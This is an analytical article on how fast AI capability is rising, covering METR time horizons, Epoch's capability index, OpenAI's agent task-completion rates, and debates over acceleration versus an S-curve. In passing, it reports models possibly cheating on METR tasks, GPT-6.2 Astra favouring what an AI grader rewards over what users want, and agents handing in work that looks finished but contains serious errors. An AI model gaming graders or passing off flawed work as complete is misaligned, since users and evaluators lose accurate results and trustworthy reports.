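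The time horizon has a true zero, so two hours is twice one hour. But Lewis finds the results absurd if hours measure ability directly. METR's corrected figures give Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 719 minutes. The 426-minute gain between these consecutive versions would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the exponential trend partly reflects how long tasks take people. If that time grows exponentially as tasks get harder, steady growth in AI ability would look exponential when measured in human hours.

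### Can time, money or prediction anchor a scale?

Measuring task length in hours can be useful even if it doesn't measure intelligence. The claim that AI systems can complete tasks twice as long as they could seven months ago is about tasks, so its truth doesn't seem to depend on how anyone defines ability. It doesn't imply that the systems are twice as intelligent.

Money can provide a unit too. In METR's *Metrics of Agent Ability* (2026), Tom Cunningham described the "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an AI agent does at least as well as a person who spends the same amount. Agents usually do better on small budgets and people on large ones. If an agent does at least as well as a person on any budget up to $500 but worse on larger ones, its expenditure horizon is $500.

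This measure stops working once AI does better than people at every budget, because there is no crossing point. Cunningham notes that a cost ratio would still work. If a person needs $500 to reach some result and an agent needs $50, the ratio is 10, and it can keep rising after the agent overtakes people.

The price of a task is not always a good guide to how hard it is for a machine. OpenAI found that the price of the freelance programming jobs in its SWE-Lancer benchmark did not predict which ones a model could complete, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option because people care directly about revenue and jobs, but these measures also depend on how quickly businesses adopt the technology.

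Prediction error also has natural units, because it is calculated from probabilities. Lewis compares such measures to human reaction times. A person who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent, and likewise a model that predicts text twice as well is not necessarily twice as good at anything else.

A commenter on *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that even temperature is partly a convention. Going from 10 to 100 kelvin could count as the same size step as going from 100 to 1,000, yet scientists still build models that predict the results they care about. Measures of AI can be useful in the same way without being the only correct scale of intelligence.

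Some comparisons don't depend on the choice of scale. If a free model matches the scores that the best model had a year earlier, it is a year behind whether the axis shows points, hours or dollars. The same is true of the date on which a machine first completes a given task. A claim that intelligence is accelerating does depend on the scale, so it is much more convincing if the same upward bend appears on several scales built from different tasks.

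## How fast has machine intelligence risen, on tests and in real work?

AI models have improved quickly since 2023 on nearly every measure that covers the whole period. In METR's tests, the best model in March 2023 completed tasks that take a person about 4 minutes half the time. By February 2026, the best model had the same success rate on tasks that take a person about 12 hours. OpenAI's agents also complete more of the long jobs its researchers give them than they did in early 2026. But the jobs that agents at OpenAI and Google finish reliably would take a person minutes, not the hours you would expect from the benchmarks. Some of that gap comes from differences in how people time the tasks.

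### The leading models since 2023

Epoch AI re-estimates every model's score when it updates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a fair comparison needs figures from a single version. These are the scores of some of the models that led the index, as they stood on 1 September 2026:

| Leading model | Released | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
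| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | Sets the scale |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Sets the scale |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

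GPT-4 led for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by just 0.3 points. The best score rose by 16.5 points in 2024, 12.4 in 2025 and 7.4 in the first half of 2026. Most of the 2024 gain came after June, with OpenAI's first reasoning models. No model released between June and mid-August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5, though Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came within 1.5 points. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September, too late for this version.

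The ranges are wide enough that the order of neighbouring models is often uncertain. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are less than a point apart, and each has a range about six points wide. Mixing versions of the index would add an error about as large as these differences. In June, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September both scores were about a point and a half higher for the same models.

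The time other developers take to catch up measures pace in a way that doesn't depend on the size of an ECI point. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026, slightly more than the best model had scored in February. Small models are about a year behind. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights, scored 145.0 in April 2026, level with the model that led the index in March 2025.

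### From two seconds to twelve hours

METR's time horizons go back further, to GPT-2 in 2019. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's figures for most of these models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
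| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | Roughly 16 hours |

That is an increase of more than 20,000-fold in seven years. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled about seven and a half times while the ECI rose by 29 points. This is about 3.9 points per doubling, close to the four or five for earlier models.

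The most recent figures are very uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66, a 13-fold range that is wider than the fourfold rise the table appears to show from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. METR had already tried to reduce this uncertainty in January 2026 by expanding its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubling the number that take a person at least eight hours. There are still only 31 of these long tasks, so METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives the same caution when it reports roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

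METR's chart also has gaps. Its results page listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Each evaluation takes METR one to two weeks, because it runs a model six times on every task and then has people check the runs where the model may have cheated.

In about three and a half months of 2025, the length of task that a model could complete half the time doubled, but the length it could complete 80% of the time hardly changed. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, both on METR's older set of tasks. On the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

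In early 2026 the pattern reversed, and the 80% horizon grew faster than the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon more than tripled, from about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The 50% horizon rose only from 12 hours to roughly 16. Part of the difference probably comes from the test, which has so few very long tasks that the 50% figure has little room to rise, while the 80% figure is still in a range that METR can measure.

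In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls 50% a low bar and considers reliability the central problem with generative AI. The figures above partly address this concern, since reliability has improved, at least at the 80% level. But he is right that nobody has good data at 95% or 99%, and that the tasks are nearly all software work. He also attributes much of the recent progress to the tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code, and less to the models themselves. That matters for explaining the trend, but users benefit either way.

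*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), reruns METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human time for each task. METR averages only successful attempts, which probably understates the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. Counting the failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

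### Three hard tests and a list of open problems

Some tests that models almost completely failed in 2025 or early 2026 are now close to solved:

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

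Tier 4 is the hardest part of the FrontierMath collection. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. The early score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025), and the later score, 90% for Claude Fable 5.1, comes from Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*.

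ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. People could solve all of them when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports a score of 79% eight months later. His *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same standard setup but 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The 30-point difference supports Marcus's point that the software around a model can matter a great deal.

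These pairs overstate the general pace a little, because test designers pick problems that current models fail. On other tests, models were still scoring well below the maximum in September 2026. Journal du Net reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 58% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, and 41% on AutomationBench, which covers routine business processes. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56% and 31%.

Open research problems are a better check, because nobody can have put the answers in the training data. In October 2026, OpenAI published solutions or partial progress on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Claude Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics. No model from 2023 could do anything comparable. However,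 proofs suit AI unusually well, because a computer or an expert can check whether they are correct.

### METR's harder tasks

METR responded to the shortage of long tasks with a new round of testing, published on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development.

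*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities continued to improve exponentially. The article puts the doubling time in METR's earlier chart at four months, while METR reported seven months for 2019 to 2025.

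Models did much worse where success depends on judgment. In one exercise, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, a normal part of its staff's work. The METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another exercise, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models still improved at test design. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". It is unclear how this fits with the finding that no design was useful. Perhaps a design can be competent without being one that METR would want to run. Either way, the best models are near the minimum standard for this work, while they score almost 100% on some of the hardest mathematics tests.

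The way developers train models helps to explain the difference. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check within minutes whether an attempt succeeded, as it can by running tests on code. It might take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and experts might disagree even then. Developers can't easily produce millions of graded examples of good judgment, and for the same reason METR can't easily measure it. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. So the weak results show where models stood in late 2026, but not how quickly their judgment is improving.

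Users of the newest models describe a similar split. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often struggles to work out what the user wants. He also finds it good at producing what an AI grader would reward, even when that isn't what the user wants.

Ethan Mollick had a better experience with Claude Fable 5.2. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes asking it to turn a small keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights and the knob, and wrote six playable games on the first attempt.

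Mollick also asked the model for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about public projects before they went out to bid. It then read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Benchmarks rarely include such open-ended work. But it is much easier to judge whether a business plan is plausible than whether the business will make money, and Mollick concludes that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

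### What OpenAI's agents complete

AI companies can see how their models perform on jobs that employees need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own, and groups the tasks by how long a person would need. For tasks of two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

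Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The figures below come from OpenAI and from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, while the other rows are more specific jobs.

| Kind of work | Completed by agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
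| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

Some of the lowest rates are for writing and running complex software, even though programming is supposed to be these models' strongest skill. One likely reason is that the company's own systems are large and unusual, and mistakes in them can be expensive. TechRadar adds that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious errors.

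It is possible to convert OpenAI's success rates into rough time horizons with METR's curve. Suppose the typical task in each group is at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, which is 2 hours 50 minutes for the shorter group and 5 hours 40 minutes for the longer one. Two success rates are then enough to fix the two unknowns in the curve, the horizon h and the slope β:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase |
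|---|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, about as fast as in METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon would need about a year and a half. The agents became much better at long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones. The 50% and 80% horizons diverged in a similar way in METR's tests in late 2025.

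The 50% figures are more trustworthy than the 80% ones, because the 80% figures require extrapolating the curve a long way, from tasks of several hours to tasks of a quarter of an hour. Both also depend on which tasks researchers choose to give to agents. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (Infobae, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. If researchers learn which tasks suit an agent and stop delegating the rest, the success rate rises even with the same model. But people who trust a better model may give it harder work, which would make the improvement look smaller.

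The success rates also leave out the cost. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. At the 90th percentile, the figure rose from $11,000 to $23,000. Some of the additional success may therefore come from longer runs and more attempts, and the work might not be worth those prices to an ordinary company.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

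Naam thinks these records discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and agents at Google on tasks that take about 9 minutes. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Google DeepMind published its figures alongside its Gemini Argon model and for only one period, so they show no trend.

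He compares these times with the horizons that benchmarks imply. METR has not measured most of the newest models, so he estimates their horizons from their ECI scores. Among the models METR did test, a gain of about five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon, and he extends that relationship to the newer models. The resulting horizon for OpenAI's models is 33 times as long as their real one, which works out to roughly 9 hours. For Google's models it is 41 times as long, or roughly 6 hours.

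Both of those are extrapolations. The longest 80% horizon that Naam takes from METR's own chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. So about half of the 33-fold figure comes from measurement and the rest from extending a trend. The 15-fold gap is probably too small, though, because OpenAI's agents were running on newer models by October.

METR and OpenAI also time people differently. METR pays skilled people who have never seen the project to do the task, and says its times probably overestimate what an expert who knew the work would need. Suppose a program has a fault that its author could fix in 18 minutes, but a newcomer might first spend more than two and a half hours finding the right part of the code. For the same work by an agent, METR would record a task of about three hours, while OpenAI would record one of 18 minutes if its estimates reflect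 how long its own researchers would take.

Naam cites an estimate that this problem could account for a factor of up to ten, but argues that his gaps are too large for it to explain. However, the factors multiply, so a tenfold difference in timing would reduce the gaps from 33-fold to about 3-fold and from 41-fold to about 4-fold. The messiness of real work could plausibly account for the rest, since METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. But tenfold is the top of the estimated range. If the true factor is three, gaps of 11-fold to 14-fold remain.

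An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If 15% of requests were impossible as written, a perfect agent would succeed 85% of the time, and an agent would have to complete 94% of the feasible requests to reach 80% overall. With the October slope of 0.66, a 94% horizon is about an eighth as long as an 80% horizon. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but the result depends on how many failures he attributes to bad requests. Impossible requests would also slow the horizon's growth, because better models can't complete them either.

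Even so, the most aggressive forecasts remain too high. The original *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, forecast that AI systems would complete months-long software tasks by late 2026. Naam calculates that it overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100. The AI Futures Project had warned that benchmark times and real times could differ greatly, and has since revised its forecasts. Estimates based on company indexes are also high. Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That may be true of METR-style tasks, but nothing in OpenAI's or Google's records suggests that staff could hand over a typical week's work and expect AI to finish it.

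The gap between benchmarks and real work would matter less if both were growing at the same rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmarks by almost three years if horizons double every seven months, or by 20 months if they double every four. Naam accepts this arithmetic but argues, more importantly, that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

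OpenAI's figures support him at an 80% success rate but not at 50%, and which rate matters depends on the job. Someone who can check results quickly and discard failures can make good use of an agent that succeeds half the time. Infobae reports that two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at their busiest times. An employer who needs the work to be right without checking it would see much slower progress, and even an 80% success rate would usually be too low.

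## Has machine intelligence begun to improve faster?

On most of the measures researchers have tested, the best AI models began to improve about twice as fast during 2024, around the time the first reasoning models came out. The pace has been roughly steady since then, so this looks more like a single speed-up than continuing acceleration. The evidence comes from a small number of models, and mostly from mathematics and programming.

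### How to test for a change of pace

A line with a bend always fits past scores at least as well as a straight line, because the analyst can put the bend wherever it most improves the fit. Random scatter nearly always contains something that looks like a bend, so spotting one on a chart and fitting a line to each side is weak evidence that progress sped up.

Statisticians can penalize a curve for its flexibility by using the Akaike or Bayesian information criterion (AIC or BIC). Each combines the size of the curve's errors with a penalty for every number the analyst had to fit, and lower scores are better. A tougher test is to fit each curve to only the earlier data and see which one best predicts the later data.

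The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 are enough for a small version of this test. One forecast below comes from a straight line through every model that led the index between GPT-4's release and the end of 2025. The other comes from a line through only the leading reasoning models, which begin in September 2024. Four models took the lead in the first half of 2026:

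| Model | Actual ECI | Forecast from all leaders | Forecast from reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 155.2 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.2 | 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 157.9 | 159.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.5 | 160.7 |
| Average error | | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The line for reasoning models predicts only slightly better, because nine of the fourteen models used to fit the other line were also reasoning models. Both forecasts were generally too low. That could mean progress sped up again in 2026, but each score is uncertain by two or three points. Epoch AI also calculated the 2025 scores using later results, so nobody could have made exactly these forecasts at the time.

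### The bend in April 2024

Epoch AI first reported a speed-up using ECI scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that set a new record and fitted two straight lines joined at a break. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the break and chose the one that left the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it.

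With 17 data points, AIC adds a penalty of 2 for each fitted number and BIC adds 2.8. The bent line needs two more fitted numbers than the straight one, but its scores were still lower, and therefore better, at 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. By Epoch AI's calculation, that favours the bend by about 13 to 1 on AIC and 6 to 1 on BIC. This evidence is decent but not overwhelming, and it probably favours the bend slightly too much, because the penalty counts the best of 5,000 dates as just one more fitted number. The 90% range for the speed-up was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

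The range for the date of the break was March 2023 to August 2024. This casts some doubt on the idea that reasoning models caused the change, because OpenAI released the first one on 12 September 2024.

The bend may appear too early partly because Epoch AI forced the two lines to meet. If scores jumped in September 2024 and then rose faster, joined lines could approximate the jump only by bending before it. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the results are consistent with this explanation. On the day the first reasoning models came out, their line was 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, which is nearly nine months of progress at the older pace. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in February 2024.

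### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a more demanding test with hidden data. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, one was a line that could bend, and one used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five curved upward continuously, ranging from a very gentle curve to a hyperbola.

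For each curve, Epoch AI started with the first four or five data points, predicted all the later ones, and recorded the errors. Then it added one more data point and repeated this. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead, so it couldn't pick whichever period gave the most striking result. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same each time.

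Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, the pair of separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the test doesn't establish the exact growth rate or rule out continuing acceleration.

The separate lines have an advantage over the April 2024 bend because the type of model determines where one line stops and the other starts, so nobody had to search the scores for the best date. But when the analysts chose this division in 2026, they already knew that reasoning models had done well.

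WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its results best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at that kind of work. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the rate of improvement.

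In *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, the statistician Alexander Barry, who worked on the analysis and has since taken charge of the ECI, calls the evidence for acceleration "pretty conclusive". His assessment seems right for the tasks these measures cover.

### What changed when reasoning models arrived

"Reasoning models" is shorthand for several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers used much more reinforcement learning, models began to write out long chains of reasoning, and users let them spend more computation on each answer. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes.

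If this explanation is right, the faster pace might not last. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the training budget, developers would need faster growth in total computing, or another advance of similar size, to sustain that pace.

### Fourteen points a year against six

In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the two lines with scores from the 1st of that month. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, based on 13 models. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, based on 10 models.

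The slower figure depends heavily on GPT-4. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* calls the model an outlier at its launch, and no model since has led the ECI for much more than three months. Starting the line at an unusually high score makes it flatter than the typical trend. Refitting without GPT-4 raises the slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year and reduces the increase in pace from 2.2-fold to 1.3-fold. Progress among ordinary models may therefore have picked up in early 2024, before reasoning models existed, which would be another explanation for the April break.

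Leaving out GPT-4 also removes a real year in which almost nothing improved on the best score. Epoch AI's first analysis included models from before GPT-4 and still found a slow early pace of 8.3 points a year, though the scores for those early models are very uncertain. Even the steeper line reaches only about 154 when extended to September 2026, far below the scores of the best models that month. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, but the jump in 2024 remains.

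### A faster line or a rising curve?

If the pace changed only once, the best ECI score will keep rising by about 14 points a year. If progress is still accelerating, the yearly gains will get larger.

The same is true of time horizons, where the question is whether the doubling time is still shrinking. Time horizons have typically doubled with each gain of four or five ECI points. At that rate, 6.4 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 7.5 to 9.4 months, and 14 points a year to a doubling every 3.4 to 4.3 months. If the pace changed only once, task length would therefore still grow exponentially, at a constant rate about twice the earlier one.

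ECI scores so far suggest that improvement sped up once, rather than continuing to accelerate. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But two years is a short period, and the result depends on the starting point. If the first period begins with o1, three months after o1-mini, its rate falls to 11.5 points a year, and improvement may still have been accelerating somewhat.

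Epoch AI also extended the line for reasoning models past the end of its data. In late August 2026 the line had reached 165.0, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, was still at 162.5. GPT-6 Astra then came out, and Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives it a score of 166, compared with 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the 1 September version of the index, so the same four-point lead would put GPT-6 Astra at about 165 in that version, within about a point of the line's forecast for September.

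The forecast for 26 November 2026 is 168.6, with a 90% range of 165.0 to 174.7. By then two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the top places on the ECI. To match the forecast, the better of them would have to score three to four points above GPT-6 Astra on the September scale. Even a model no better than GPT-6 Astra would be at the lower edge of the range, so November's result alone could hardly refute the trend.

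We can't tell from the newest scores which of these happened, because Epoch AI has changed how it calculates the index (Barry, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, 2026). The formula behind the index reaches 100% only at infinite ability, so Epoch AI has to cap perfect scores. Tim H reports that the results depend on where the cap is set (*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, 2026). The cap matters most for the newest models, which get the most perfect scores.

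### The shrinking doubling time at METR

In January 2026 METR published Time Horizon 1.1, a new set of estimates based on a larger collection of tasks. Over the whole period since 2019, the 50% time horizon still doubled every seven months or so. The more recent trends were faster, and the new tasks made them look faster still:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
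|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not run the oldest models on the new tasks, so the first row uses their old results in both columns. The 90-day figure has the weakest support, since it covers only two years and METR gives no confidence interval for it.

Changing the tasks made a big difference to the apparent pace of improvement. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made the trend steeper, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but have a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times are estimates.

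Later results left the trend since 2023 almost unchanged. The writer Dror Poleg, who tracks METR's data, puts the doubling time at about 129 days, counting models up to April 2026. This supports the view that the pace changed only once, although the newest models could already complete tasks nearly as long as METR could reliably measure.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of 14 January 2026 shows how hard it was to choose between the old trend and the new one. The best measured time horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra, a researcher at METR, raised this to 24 hours to allow for the possibility that progress had sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40 hours.

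Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the forecast already seemed much too conservative, and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence by itself, since its 95% confidence interval began at 5.3 hours, barely above the previous record. But METR also had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

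METR can't check either forecast with these tasks because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. But if the time horizon doubled every 129 days, it would have passed 24 hours by mid-June.

Cotra also describes how time horizons could start growing faster without a matching gain in intelligence. Debugging one fault is hard to divide among several people, but a project that would take one person a year can usually be split into many smaller jobs. If AI systems can handle two-week jobs and keep good records, a team of them might complete projects of almost any length. The time horizon would then rise sharply, even if each system had improved only a little. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly could take two months.

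### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a slowdown just as well. They took 15 models that had set records on METR's original tasks, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted an S-curve:

time horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI's formula, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set the steepness and timing. The midpoint was 6 June 2025, so by this account growth had already begun to slow.

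An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, released on either side of this curve's midpoint, had time horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes.

Later models exceeded the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the paper's data and reached a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. METR published that figure in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date. The confidence interval for that figure included the ceiling, but Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours. Part of that increase comes from METR's new tasks, which lengthened GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage would bring it to only about five hours.

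The S-curve had seemed to fit very well, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. But this comparison measures errors in minutes, so the longest horizons dominate it. Missing GPT-5.1 Codex Max's horizon of about 160 minutes by 10% adds 256 to the total squared error, while overstating GPT-2's 2-second horizon by a factor of ten adds less than 0.1. METR fits its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, so equal percentage errors count equally. Ge and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't fair, and say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

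Their other model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the abilities of the base model and one for reasoning:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

They prove that when several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints are multiplied together, the product grows roughly exponentially until the last midpoint, then flattens. On this view, reasoning began driving progress just as gains from base models were slowing, and only another breakthrough can keep the trend going. The estimated midpoints are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, then levels off.

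That leaves only a few months of relevant data. As the forecast would suggest, no model took the lead on the ECI between early June and the end of August 2026, but GPT-6 Astra then brought the best score back to the trend. OpenAI's figures for prediction error improved sharply in 2026, which is also evidence against base models having levelled off in late 2024. METR's test can't settle the question, because it would give similar results whether time horizons levelled off above 16 hours or kept rising.

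The argument about breakthroughs is more convincing than the dates. Computing power kept growing for decades because new techniques replaced exhausted ones, and AI progress may depend on this too. METR's objection to S-curves, that small changes in the early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling, also applies here. It is therefore equally hard to predict a plateau from such data or to rule one out.

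### Mostly mathematics and programming

Three of Epoch AI's four measures show a speed-up, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they overlap. The mathematics index uses FrontierMath and a set of competition problems that also count towards the ECI. METR's tasks are mostly software work, another major part of the ECI. If test designers have increasingly chosen problems that suit reasoning models, as Gregory Lewis suspects, all three measures could exaggerate the speed-up.

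Models don't improve equally even in mathematics and programming, the two fields that suit reinforcement learning best. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 170 on a version of the ECI limited to mathematics but at 164 on one limited to software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A small change in the mix of tests could therefore change which model leads, and by how much.

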